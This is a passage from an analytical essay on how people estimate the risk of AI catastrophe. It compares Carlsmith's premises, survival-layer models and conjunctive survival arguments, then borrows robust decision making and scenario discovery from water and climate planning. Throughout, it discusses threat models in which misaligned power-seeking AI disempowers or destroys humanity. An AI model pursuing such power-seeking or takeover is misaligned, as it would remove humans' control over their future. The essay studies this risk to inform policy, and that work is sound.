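Cappelen and colleagues mention that a layer could be added for "other survival stories." Grossi shows that the resulting risk depends heavily on how many stories that layer contains. If the layer as a whole has a 50% chance of holding, the moderate optimist's risk halves to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%, and with ten it falls to 0.006%. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, or how they would affect the known layers, he thinks there is no sensible basis for assigning the extra layer even a range of probabilities.

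One candidate for such a story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. Dung argues that Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect this possibility, although they count a stable conflict between misaligned systems as an extreme case of oversight. He thinks whether the estimator had a scenario in mind when choosing the number matters more than whether the category logically includes it. If she was picturing engineers with an off switch, her figure for oversight is too low, even if her definition of oversight also covers conflict between AI systems.

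His remedy is to make both kinds of estimate. Survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because the estimator may have missed ways to survive, and destruction stories give a lower bound, because she may have missed ways to fail. If her lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

This test is useful only when both bounds come from the same person and use the same deadline and definition of catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% shouldn't be read as a narrow range, because the first covers the period to 2070 and the second covers millennia. The bounds also depend on the person's credences, so someone who is too hopeful about all four layers will get an "upper bound" that is too low.

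In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept many competing systems as a fifth survival story and agree that in principle their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They give the analogy of a host who lists the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it will usually include the real reason. However, the host can draw on having seen many people miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilizations surviving superintelligent AI.

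They also question how much safety competing systems would provide. If half of the systems were aligned and all of them bargained peacefully, humanity might end up with about half of the available resources, which is better than a 50% chance of losing everything. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity, or alignment might make systems less capable and weaken their bargaining position.

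Vredenburgh (2025) raises a different objection in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubting that one successful layer is always enough. She contrasts sudden disasters with risks that accumulate. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks gradually run down their reserves until a shock they could once have absorbed brings down the system. AI systems of moderate ability, spread through the economy, politics and the military, could make society fragile in a similar way, so a technical plateau might not make anyone safe.

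Cappelen and colleagues answer that if such systems could destroy humanity over hundreds of years, they would count as powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau. This preserves the formula but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, so its estimated probability should fall. If it falls from 50% to 30%, the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. Vredenburgh also wants the definition of an existential threat to include a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Broadening the definition this way can only raise the risk estimate.

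Two more replies concern the probabilities assigned to the layers. Rory Svarc argues that alignment is plausible because conflicting goals need not end in destruction, as relations between states show. Cappelen and colleagues respond that states deter one another because they have comparable power, which might not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because such unrest has usually only delayed new machines, and unrest in one country does little to change policy in another.

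### When survival is the narrow target

In the four-layer model, humanity needs only one thing to go right, but Nate Soares thinks it needs many. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he agreed that the risk is at least 5% but considered that figure much too low. A year later he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He explained that people had misunderstood him as predicting that humanity would hit the small target of catastrophe, when he thinks survival is the small target.

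His requirements fall into three groups. The world has to be in a state where a leading developer has enough time and a workable plan for using AI to make the world safe. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. And the organization that builds the system has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, without splitting up or leaking the technology. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses "disjunctive" for a model like his, in which any one of several conditions can cause the catastrophe.

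Multiplying cautious estimates now makes survival, rather than catastrophe, look unlikely, even when each estimate sounds hopeful. If survival depends on meeting ten requirements, and each has an 80% chance of being met, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving.

Soares anticipates the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, mainly because a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Listing more requirements can't push his estimate of survival much below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each of ten requirements with 95% probability, its chance of survival is at least about 6%, even if it has no chance otherwise.

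He also grants that good performance on one requirement could make up for failure on another, so not all of them are strictly necessary. A commenter noticed a larger gap, which is that Soares never states as a premise that an early rogue system would defeat humanity. If people could usually recover from such a system, many of his requirements would be necessary for avoiding harm but not for survival. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise covers this question.

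Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks the six premises lead people to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would take over. He would rather ask how humanity reaches a stable position in which no developer deploys a system that disempowers people. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of never deploying such a system, the chance that all ten avoid it is 35%. Very high credences for the later premises might therefore be correct even though they feel overconfident.

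Carlsmith replied that a search for winning positions covers too much that his report leaves out, including human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could say more about the need to stop every developer. Lifland's credences for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he estimated a 35% to 40% chance of catastrophe by any route involving AI. He reached a high number despite the wording of the premises, though it may have influenced others.

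An argument can be divided into routes to disaster without leaving any out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every case in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. These five categories cover every case by definition, and humanity must prevent all of them to survive. But their probabilities still have to be estimated. If humanity had an even chance of preventing each one, independently of the others, its chance of survival would be about 3%.

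### Letting alignment come first

Carlsmith's premises give every event a deadline of 2070 but no date of its own. Froolow's second essay adds dates. It describes Carlsmith's argument as a hurdles race in which the AI is the only runner and the only question is whether it finishes. Froolow adds two competitors, a solution to alignment and a catastrophe unrelated to AI, and asks which of the three finishes first.

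The data come from a 2022 survey of people who discuss AI risk. The model keeps the probability of each hurdle fixed at the survey average but draws the time between events at random, so any change in the result comes from the new structure. Allowing alignment and catastrophe to occur in either order reduces the risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only those medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late, even though the dates are very uncertain and about 20% of responses put alignment first. If the two dates were independent, with medians of 2055 and 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years each, alignment would come first about 41% of the time.

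The essay also shows how the date of AI's invention affects the risk, which the six premises can't. When Froolow moved the invention from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Froolow was not confident that the model could precisely estimate the benefit of each year's delay.

Some of the reduction only moves probability to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other disasters that occur before AI can cause a catastrophe. The model also treats alignment as one event that reduces the risk to zero, which Froolow concedes is probably unrealistic. And some respondents may already have lowered their credences because they expected a solution in time. If so, the model counts that expectation twice, and the true effect is smaller than a third.

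### A tree that readers fill in

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, tried to find a structure that people with very different views could all accept. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tree of possible worlds. Readers choose the danger and the time frame, then set two kinds of probability, how likely each branch is and how likely the danger is within it. If A is the set of worlds in which AI makes event E more likely, then

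P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

The tree divides the AI branch by whether the danger comes mainly from one dominant system or several. It divides the single-system branch by whether the system has an internal model of the catastrophe, and then by whether it expects to cause one. The project's second post defines the branches at each level so that they add up to 100% without overlapping. Adding a branch therefore doesn't automatically lower the total, as adding a premise tends to do, or raise it, as adding a route to disaster does.

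The site also calculates how far each input moves the total, and compares two people to find their cruxes. In one example, persuading person A that the chance of catastrophe in worlds with several AI systems is 15% instead of 10% raises A's total by 2.2 points, which implies that A gives those worlds a weight of about 44%. Agreeing on one input can also push two people's totals further apart. If A is less pessimistic than B on that input but more pessimistic on all the others, adopting B's figure makes A more pessimistic still. For uncertain inputs, the site can take the extremes of each range or run a Monte Carlo simulation, but the simulation draws each input independently, ignoring any correlation between them.

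Several readers objected that the branches were in the wrong places. They thought it hardly mattered whether an AI system had a model of the catastrophe, and they wanted questions about the speed of progress, the prospects of current alignment methods and the chance of a treaty. Herrington replied that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The team had chosen distinctions that everyone could accept as logically valid, which are not necessarily the ones people disagree about.

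Even within the project, participants drew different trees. *Are we locked into p doom*, a post by one of them, describes another version the group worked on together. It divided the capacity of AI models into a dozen parts but the external environment into only two, human policy and the capacity for continued development. Building the tree had some value in itself, because the team had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise aligned system might cause a catastrophe by mistake, and came to see this as significantly more likely.

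### Why even odds are not neutral

If someone who knows nothing about AI enters 50% for every probability, hoping to avoid bias, the answer depends entirely on the argument's structure, as these calculations show.

| Structure, with 50% at every step | Risk |
|---|---|
| Four layers, plus four unlisted survival stories | 0.39% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Four layers, plus one unlisted survival story | 3.1% |
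| Four layers | 6.25% |
| Four layers, with oversight split into two kinds | 9.4% |
| Four layers, with oversight split into three kinds | 10.4% |
| AI Safety Camp tree | 50% |
| Five pathways that humanity must block | 97% |

A person who gives each of four layers an even chance of working is almost 94% sure of survival. To put survival at 50%, she would have to give each layer only about a 16% chance. The tree gives 50% because it takes the chance of catastrophe in each kind of world as a direct input, and setting that chance to even is already a very pessimistic assumption. She can be indifferent about the layers, the pathways or the final outcome, but not about all of them at once, and her ignorance is no basis for choosing one over another.

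When people avoid extreme probabilities, adding conditions for catastrophe lowers their estimate of its probability, whether the conditions are premises that must be true or protective layers that must fail. Adding conditions for survival raises the estimate. Correlation between the layers also raises it, because they tend to fail together, while correlation between the conditions for survival lowers it, because humanity tends to meet them together. The estimate is higher for a longer period or a broader definition of catastrophe, and lower if the argument allows for the possibility that alignment is solved first.

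Some of these changes raise questions about the world that a reader of the six premises could overlook, such as whether rival AI systems would restrain one another and whether alignment will come in time. Other changes only divide a claim she has already considered. So if splitting oversight into two kinds moves her total from 6.25% to 9.4%, her original 50% for that claim was probably a placeholder.

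## How water and climate planners test policies over many futures

Planners who can't agree on a forecast, or even on a model, can still compare policies by testing each one under many assumptions. The approach grew partly out of a dispute at RAND in 1982. While a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged RAND's combat modelers to predict the war. The modelers had two months and knew which forces each side had, but they declined, saying their models offered insight and not predictions. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

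### What a model can show when it cannot predict

A decade later, Bankes (1992) argued in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* that some very large simulations, such as those of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions, work well because engineers can check them against experiments. Nobody can run such experiments to check a combat model of World War III. Modelers can test parts of the model or confirm that its general behavior looks realistic, but Bankes thinks this only reduces the uncertainty.

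Adding detail to a simulation can make it look realistic without making it accurate. Bankes imagines a combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, until its operators can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results.

He proposed treating each run as an experiment on the assumptions. A run shows what follows if they are true, and it is no evidence that they are true. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) contrasts this use with the more familiar one, in which a model gathers existing knowledge into a package for predicting how a system will behave. Exploratory runs can still support a policy argument in several ways:

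- A single plausible run in which a plan fails refutes the claim that the plan is safe whatever happens.
- If a policy does well even under the assumptions least favorable to it, nobody has to settle which assumptions are right.
- Comparing runs can show where extra spending changes the outcome and where it makes no difference.

Carlsmith's premises provide an example of a policy that remains worthwhile under unfavorable assumptions. The risk-halving measure considered earlier was worth its cost whenever the risk was above 0.2%. In the ranges used for the simulations, the risk never falls below about 0.5%, so the measure is worth buying no matter how the values within those ranges are weighted. But Thorstad's credences lie far outside the ranges, and on his numbers the measure costs more than it is worth.

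Analysts can't run every plausible model, and Bankes accepts that choosing which cases to try takes human judgment. He compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people keep track of a complicated argument but doesn't make it more convincing. He also recommends several small models designed around the question instead of one large model meant to answer everything. For AI risk, that would mean trying the four-layer argument and others alongside the six premises, and varying the numbers in each.

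### The steps of robust decision making

RAND researchers turned these ideas into robust decision making, or RDM. In conventional decision analysis, the parties first agree on the probabilities and then calculate which policy is best. RDM reverses the order. It starts with a proposed policy and looks for the conditions that would make it fail, so people who disagree about the future can still discuss the same plan. The process has five steps:

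1. **Frame the decision.** Analysts and decision makers list their goals, the policies available and the uncertainties, and choose a model that connects them.
2. **Run each policy over many futures.** Every run combines one policy with one complete set of assumptions.
3. **Find where the policy fails.** A statistical search called scenario discovery looks for a short description of the conditions that the failures have in common.
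4. **Compare the trade-offs.** One policy may cost more but fail less often, or do better in dry futures and worse in wet ones.
5. **Revise.** The group designs policies to deal with the failures, adds futures it had overlooked, and runs the models again.

Planners organize the first step with a table called XLRM, which stands for exogenous uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and measures of performance. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015), a set of case studies based on interviews with water agencies, includes the version that the US Bureau of Reclamation used for the Colorado River.

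| Part | What goes in it | Colorado River study |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Conditions the planners don't control or can't foresee | River flow, demand for water, and the rules for running the reservoirs after 2026 |
| L: levers | Policies they could choose | Current management, and four packages of measures that save water or add to the supply |
| R: relationships | The model that links policies and conditions to results | A simulation of the rivers, users and 12 reservoirs, month by month to 2060 |
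| M: measures | What counts as a good or bad result | Water deliveries, hydropower, water quality, flood control, recreation and wildlife habitat |

The revised policies often combine shaping actions, which make the dangerous conditions less likely, with hedging actions, which limit the damage if those conditions occur. In the AI case, alignment research would be a shaping action. Building the ability to slow development, as Carlsmith recommends, would be a hedging action.

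### Plans that change on a signal

A plan that works in every future may be very expensive because it must protect against conditions that may never occur. Adaptive plans avoid some of this cost by delaying part of the decision. They specify what to do now, which signs to watch (signposts), and the level of each sign at which planners will take a specific further action (triggers). Planners who map out several possible sequences of these actions call them adaptive pathways. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists this approach alongside RDM and notes that people have mostly applied such methods to water.

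Delaying a decision is useful only if the option will still be there later. Denver's water utility, for example, considered buying land for a possible reservoir. The purchase would keep the site available without committing the utility to the cost of permits and construction.

Fixing the triggers in advance also makes it harder to put off action each time the signs get worse. But a trigger that is too sensitive leads to spending on false alarms, and one that is too strict may leave too little time to build anything.

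### Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it got slightly more than half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. Its 25-year plan was to pump 75% more groundwater and increase recycling more than sixfold. The plan assumed that the climate would not change.

RAND researchers, including Robert Lempert and David Groves, tested the plan with a simulation of the region's water supplies. Climate models suggested that winter rainfall could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by as much as 20%. The team also varied water demand, the effect of climate change on imports, how much rain seeps into the groundwater, progress on the agency's projects, and future costs.

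RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports how nine plans performed in 200 futures in which rainfall declines. The nine were the existing plan, four versions that added measures immediately, and four that could add them later. A plan failed if the total cost of supplying water and covering shortages over 35 years exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency expected to pay if all its assumptions held.

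The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Failure was likely when rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less rain reached the groundwater, all at the same time. Letting the agency update the plan cut failures to about 30. Under the updating rule, the agency would invest in efficiency and capture more storm water if its five-year average reserve fell below a set level. Adding every measure at the outset removed almost all the failures.

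The team left out futures in which rainfall stays the same or increases, and it chose the 200 futures it tested to cover the plausible combinations, without claiming that they were equally likely. The plan's 120 failures therefore don't mean that it had a 60% chance of failing. The comparison between plans is more informative, because every plan faced the same 200 futures.

Lempert and Groves published a fuller analysis in 2010. *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing from the climate adaptation research project MEDIATION, reports that they found a promising strategy, which was to expand groundwater storage and recycling immediately, then add efficiency and storm water capture if shortages seemed likely. This strategy eliminated more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

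The agency decided to expand and speed up its investment in recycled water and groundwater desalination. The choice was unusually easy because local water was expected to become cheaper than imports, so acting early reduced both risk and costs. RAND notes that the model left out the staff time and political capital required, but the agency faced nothing like the tradeoff between safety and economic growth that a government would face in slowing down AI.

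### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states, as well as users in Mexico. A 1922 compact and a 1944 treaty together allot 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) From 2010 to 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states studied whether the river could supply the water owed to its users up to 2060.

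Colorado River planners combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of reservoir rules, making 23,508 futures. The rules were uncertain because the 2007 guidelines for shortages and the joint operation of Lakes Powell and Mead were due to expire in 2026. The guidelines continue in half of the futures and lapse in the other half.

Under current management, the states upstream failed to deliver enough water to those downstream 87% of the time when average flow fell by more than 8% and the driest eight years averaged below about 11 million acre-feet. Average flow did not fall that far in the past century. Lake Mead was in danger under milder conditions, when flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet over the long term and below 13 million during an eight-year drought. These conditions were present in 86% of the futures in which the lake dropped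 too low, and they had already occurred in the historical record.

The study then tested four packages of measures. One focused on reliable supply, another on the environment, a third combined all the measures in those two, and the last contained only the measures they shared. Each package was adaptive. Each year, the simulated managers checked the two lakes and the last five years of flow, and added the next measure on the list when conditions crossed a threshold. In the futures with declining supply, the reliability package and the combined package protected Lake Mead best, at $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

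Evan Bloom, a RAND researcher, extended the analysis in 2015 by varying the triggers. More sensitive triggers prevented more failures but widened the range of possible costs. Leaving management unchanged did badly in dry futures, while adopting every measure at once cost more than necessary in wet ones.

Bloom also examined how quickly managers could learn which future they were in. In one simulation, flow declines severely, but the planner initially assigns a 50% probability to a moderate decline, 25% to a severe one and 25% to anything else. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "anything else" but still isn't sure that the decline is severe. Bloom's suggested plan calls for 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 if the river stays about as dry as it has been recently. If the evidence by 2030 points to a severe decline, the target for the following decade rises above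 3.6 million.

In some futures none of the packages was enough. Bloom calculated that if the probability of the severe decline is about 30% or more, the region will probably need more radical options, such as water markets, different pricing or new technology. Here the probability comes at the end of the analysis, as a threshold. Two people who put the chance of severe decline at 5% and 20% don't have to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates are below the threshold.

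After the study, the states and the bureau went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret, without committing to a complete package for the next 50 years.

### Climate policy

Climate policy resembles AI more than water supply does, because the results depend on technology and on how people respond to it. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert published a study of whether governments should subsidize low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. They compared four policies: doing nothing, taxes only, subsidies only, and both together. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs and simulated producers who choose energy technologies with imperfect information and learn from one another's experience.

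The modelers kept 1,611 futures that matched the history of growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so a good fit to past data did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

Both policies were adaptive. The tax rose each year, but no faster than the estimated damage from a ton of carbon, and returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended when the technology had captured enough of the market, or had clearly failed to.

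Taxes alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The combination did much better than taxes alone except when climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily without help, and in those futures it did only slightly worse. Finally, the researchers had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

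Not every search finds such a policy. In 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies for spreading clean energy. He used 3,600 futures, which combined 12 climate scenarios with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, and looked for policies that would keep warming below two degrees at a tolerable cost. Whether a policy succeeded depended on how sensitive the climate was, how easily clean energy could replace fossil fuels, and how readily poorer countries could adopt the technology. No policy succeeded in every future, and in some groups of futures none met the cost limit. He therefore proposed starting with carbon taxes in each region and moving to more extensive cooperation if conditions required it.

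### Whether the method has helped

The Bureau of Reclamation told Raucher and colleagues that RDM had been successful and had won the support of all seven Colorado River states, but that the states would need much more outreach before they accepted it as their main way of making decisions. The bureau had replaced many of the method's technical terms in its report because they confused people.

Inland Empire's experience was more mixed. The agency compared RDM with ordinary scenario planning, which considers a few contrasting futures, and with a version that attached probabilities to the scenarios. The probabilistic version implied a 7% chance of a water shortage if the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals. The group rejected it early because they didn't trust the probabilities, much as Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of AI risk. In a final survey, participants rated RDM slightly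 more useful than the other two methods but found scenario planning the easiest to understand.

The agency then chose scenario planning for its later work. RDM was expensive, a consultant had to explain its charts, and most utilities lack the computing power to run it themselves. The agency most wanted a short list of dangers to monitor. Raucher and colleagues report that RDM produced one for the plan's original nine scenarios, but not when the analysts widened the search to more than 2,000.

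Their account is inconsistent about whether RDM changed anything. They write that decision makers increased their investment on the basis of RDM's results, but also that the extra analysis didn't affect the final decision. Perhaps the agency would have invested more whichever method it had used. The agency's former general manager, Richard Atwater, was unsure whether the results or the presence of a respected outside facilitator had won people over. He thought the process mattered more than the analytic tool.

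The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California has used the approach for longer. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* dates the district's use of such methods to its 2010 plan and describes another RDM study completed in 2020. A surprising early result was that the range of climate change the district considered did not threaten its plan unless something else also went wrong, such as unexpectedly high demand. The largest single threat was losing local water supplies. The district already had models developed over decades, and a manager there said that starting from scratch would have been very expensive and labor-intensive.

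Other agencies have continued to use RDM. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley* (Miro 2022) tested another Californian district's plans in 1,872 futures and identified signs that demand might outgrow supply. Continued use suggests that agencies find the results worth paying for, but it is weak evidence that RDM improves their decisions, since nobody has compared the long-run results of similar agencies with and without it. Many of the published accounts also come from RAND, which developed the method.

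### How prediction returns

Critics can fairly object that RDM still requires prediction, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and an omitted future has no influence on the result. In eastern England, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme tested a regional water plan against a range of climate uncertainties. According to MEDIATION, the plan held up, mainly because its designers had already prepared for one of the drier climate projections. However, the researchers mostly varied one uncertainty at a time, and when they combined several, extreme conditions required more investment. They also left out some threats, such as polluted groundwater.

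The share of futures in which a policy fails also depends on how many futures of each kind a study includes. Of the 1,959 flow sequences in the Colorado study, 1,244 came from tree rings and similar records of the distant past, and only 112, or about 6%, came from climate models. The severe conditions that threatened deliveries from the upstream states appeared only in those 112. A manager who treated the share of failing futures as a probability would give the climate models a weight of 6% just because the study included so few of their runs.

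A model's structure can also contain a forecast. Robalino and Lempert didn't allow technologies to spread faster than the fastest rate observed in the past. That limit is sensible for power plants, but a similar one in a model of AI would exclude the rapid progress that worries people.

The method is still useful despite these objections, because deciding that a future is possible requires less knowledge than giving it a precise probability, and anyone who disagrees with the range can extend it and run the models again. However, when a policy fails in some futures and succeeds in others, somebody still has to judge whether the failures are likely enough to matter. RDM makes that judgment easier by identifying the conditions under which the policy fails and sometimes, as with Bloom's 30%, how likely those conditions would have to be to matter.

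### How AI catastrophe differs

Water planners have far better models than analysts of AI catastrophe do. The Colorado study drew on measurements of the river going back to 1906, and the physics of reservoirs is well understood. Carlsmith's argument has no comparable simulation, only a rule for multiplying credences. Analysts can still use exploratory modeling, which Bankes proposed for systems that nobody can test, but without such a simulation they can't treat the structure of the argument as known and vary only its inputs.

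The inputs also differ in kind. In a water study, each future is one way the world could turn out, with a specific amount of rain and demand, and the plan either works in it or doesn't. A 40% credence that alignment is difficult is someone's opinion about the world, since in any actual future alignment either is difficult or isn't. Varying the six credences therefore tests a policy against different opinions about the odds. To test it against different futures, an analyst would need a model of what happens when, for example, alignment is difficult but governments respond quickly.

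Adaptive plans need signs that appear early enough to act on. Although a reservoir falls over months or years and anyone can measure it, Bloom's planner couldn't identify a severe decline by 2040. The signs of danger from AI may be much harder to read. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seem attractive to deploy despite being dangerous, and the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected even one of their best indicators to narrow their disagreement only slightly by 2030. Unlike a river, AI companies and rival governments would also react to the plan, for instance by moving work to a country with looser rules or by rushing to finish before a trigger took effect.

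The most important difference is that water planners can usually recover from a mistake. In Inland Empire's model, a shortage cost about two and a half times the normal cost of imported water. That would be painful, but the agency would still exist and could improve its plan. If humans permanently lost control over the future, they could not buy a replacement or revise their plans.

However, people could still recover from some earlier stages of Carlsmith's argument. A trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking systems would be a disaster, but people could still respond to it, and a government could decide in advance what it would do. Such a plan would help only if there were enough time between the first large failure and the loss of control. Someone who expects no chance to respond after the first serious failure has much less reason to rely on triggers and would want most of the protection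 in place beforehand.

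## Which combinations of premises produce high risk

Water planners use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a plan fails. The same method can find the credences that imply a high risk of AI catastrophe. The analyst sets a threshold, such as a 10% risk, and marks every future above it. An algorithm then searches for a short description that fits most of the marked futures and few of the others. The description is usually a "box", a set of limits on the inputs, such as "alignment difficulty is at least 50%".

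Two measures show how well a box fits:

coverage = marked futures in the box ÷ all marked futures

density = marked futures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

A box that contains every future has 100% coverage but may have low density, and shrinking it to a single marked future raises density to 100% but leaves almost no coverage. Analysts also want a box with few limits, so that people can understand and remember it. Improving one of these qualities usually worsens another, and Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, notes that there is no all-purpose formula for trading them off.

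### How the algorithm peels

The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all the futures.
2. For each input, consider cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of its range. A slice typically holds 5% or 10% of the futures still in the box.
3. Remove the slice whose removal raises the density most.
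4. Repeat until the box holds only a small share of the futures.
5. Try pasting thin slices back on, in case an earlier cut went too far.

The method produces a sequence of ever smaller boxes, and the analyst picks the one with the best balance of coverage, density and simplicity. She can then set aside the futures in that box and search the rest for a second box. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little harm.

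Step 3 needs an adjustment when the slices differ in size. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, give an example with 110 model runs, 30 of them of interest. One input is numerical and the other is a category with three values. If PRIM chooses each cut only by the resulting density, it removes a whole category and loses five runs of interest. If it divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it takes a thin slice off the numerical input instead.

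### An early test on energy policy

In an early policy use, *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) searched the results of many model runs for the scenarios that mattered most to water managers in California. Three years later, Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert studied when a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025 would be unacceptably expensive. Their model had nine uncertain inputs, including the cost of making biofuel and the supply of cheap biomass.

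*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the open-source software package EMA Workbench, repeats the search on the same data and gets slightly different numbers. Costs were unacceptably high in 89 of the 882 futures.

| Box | Inputs limited | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box, at the end of the peeling | 6 | 100% | 51% |
| Box chosen from the sequence | 4 | 77% | 75% |
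| Same box without its weakest limit | 3 | 72% | 76% |

The last box contains the futures in which cheap biomass is scarce, backup supplies of biomass cost at least $150 a ton, and people hardly cut their fuel use when prices rise. Costs were unacceptable in 72% of these futures, compared with about 10% of all futures. A search for a second box among the remaining futures found none that was good enough, which left 21 of the expensive futures without a simple description.

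### Twenty-seven futures

Carlsmith's argument has few enough premises to work through by hand. Suppose we treat timelines and incentives as certain, assign catastrophe a probability of 95%, and let alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment each be 20%, 50% or 80%. This gives 27 futures, each a combination of credences that somebody might hold. The risk ranges from 0.8% to 49%, and it exceeds 10% in 11 of the 27.

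| Box | Futures in the box | Futures above 10% | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 27 | 11 | 41% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty at least 50% | 18 | 10 | 56% | 91% |
| High-impact failures also at least 50% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 82% |
| Disempowerment also at least 50% | 8 | 8 | 100% | 73% |

Each premise has only three levels, so the first cut to any premise removes a third of the futures, much more than real PRIM removes at each step. The three premises tie for the first cut, because removing the lowest level of any of them raises the density to 56%. The table lists alignment difficulty first, but the final box is the same whichever premise is cut first.

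The final box misses three high-risk futures. Each has two premises at 80% and one at 20%, and a risk of 12.2%. We would need a separate box for each, because any box that contains two of them also contains at least three low-risk futures. Four boxes are a poor summary of 11 futures, and it is clearer to say that the risk exceeds 10% if no premise is at 20%, or if one is at 20% and the other two are at 80%.

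The risk stays under 10% in 16 of the 19 futures where at least one premise is at 20%, and in all of those where two or more are. But someone can get a risk above 10% without being confident of any of the three premises, since even odds on all of them give 11.9%.

### Combinations instead of rankings

The three premises have the same levels and enter the formula in the same way, so each accounts for about 26% of the variance, and the remaining 21% comes from interactions. Ranking the premises by influence helps a researcher decide which one to study first, but it doesn't show the level at which a premise starts to matter, or what the others have to be for the risk to be high.

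The box also helps people see where they disagree. The ten reviewers who gave all six credences, including Carlsmith, are shown below. Timelines and incentives are set to 100% and catastrophe to 95% for everyone.

| Reviewer | Premises below 50% | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | None | 61% |
| Lifland | None | 51% |
| Nanda | None | 27% |
| Levinstein | None | 25% |
| Carlsmith | Alignment difficulty, disempowerment | 9.9% |
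| Tarsney | High-impact failures | 9.5% |
| Anon 1 | High-impact failures | 6.8% |
| Aschenbrenner | Alignment difficulty, disempowerment | 4.9% |
| Garfinkel | Alignment difficulty, disempowerment | 2.1% |
| Thorstad | All three | Under 0.001% |

The box sorts all ten correctly, although this is partly luck because Carlsmith and Tarsney are so close to the line. The middle column is more useful. Nanda and Anon 1, who are on opposite sides of 10%, disagree about whether large failures will happen. They would gain little by arguing about alignment, which both think is probably difficult. Carlsmith and Nanda both think large failures are more likely than not, so they would do better to discuss alignment and disempowerment.

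All ten could accept that the risk passes 10% if each of the three premises has a probability of at least 50%, since this is arithmetic. They would still disagree about whether the premises are that likely. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend scenario discovery for people with conflicting interests or worldviews because it shows which uncertain factors affect the decision.

Lempert (2013), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, contrasts this with the older practice in which a group picks two or so driving forces by judgment and builds scenarios around them. People who dislike the policy implications can dismiss the choice as arbitrary or self-interested. Scenarios derived from a stated test are harder to dismiss, though a critic can still object to the test.

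### The line, the levels and the grid

The most obvious objection is to the 10% line. On this grid, any line between about 7.6% and 11.8% marks the same 11 futures, but moving it further changes which futures count as high risk. The table varies the line while keeping the final box, where all three premises are at 50% or more.

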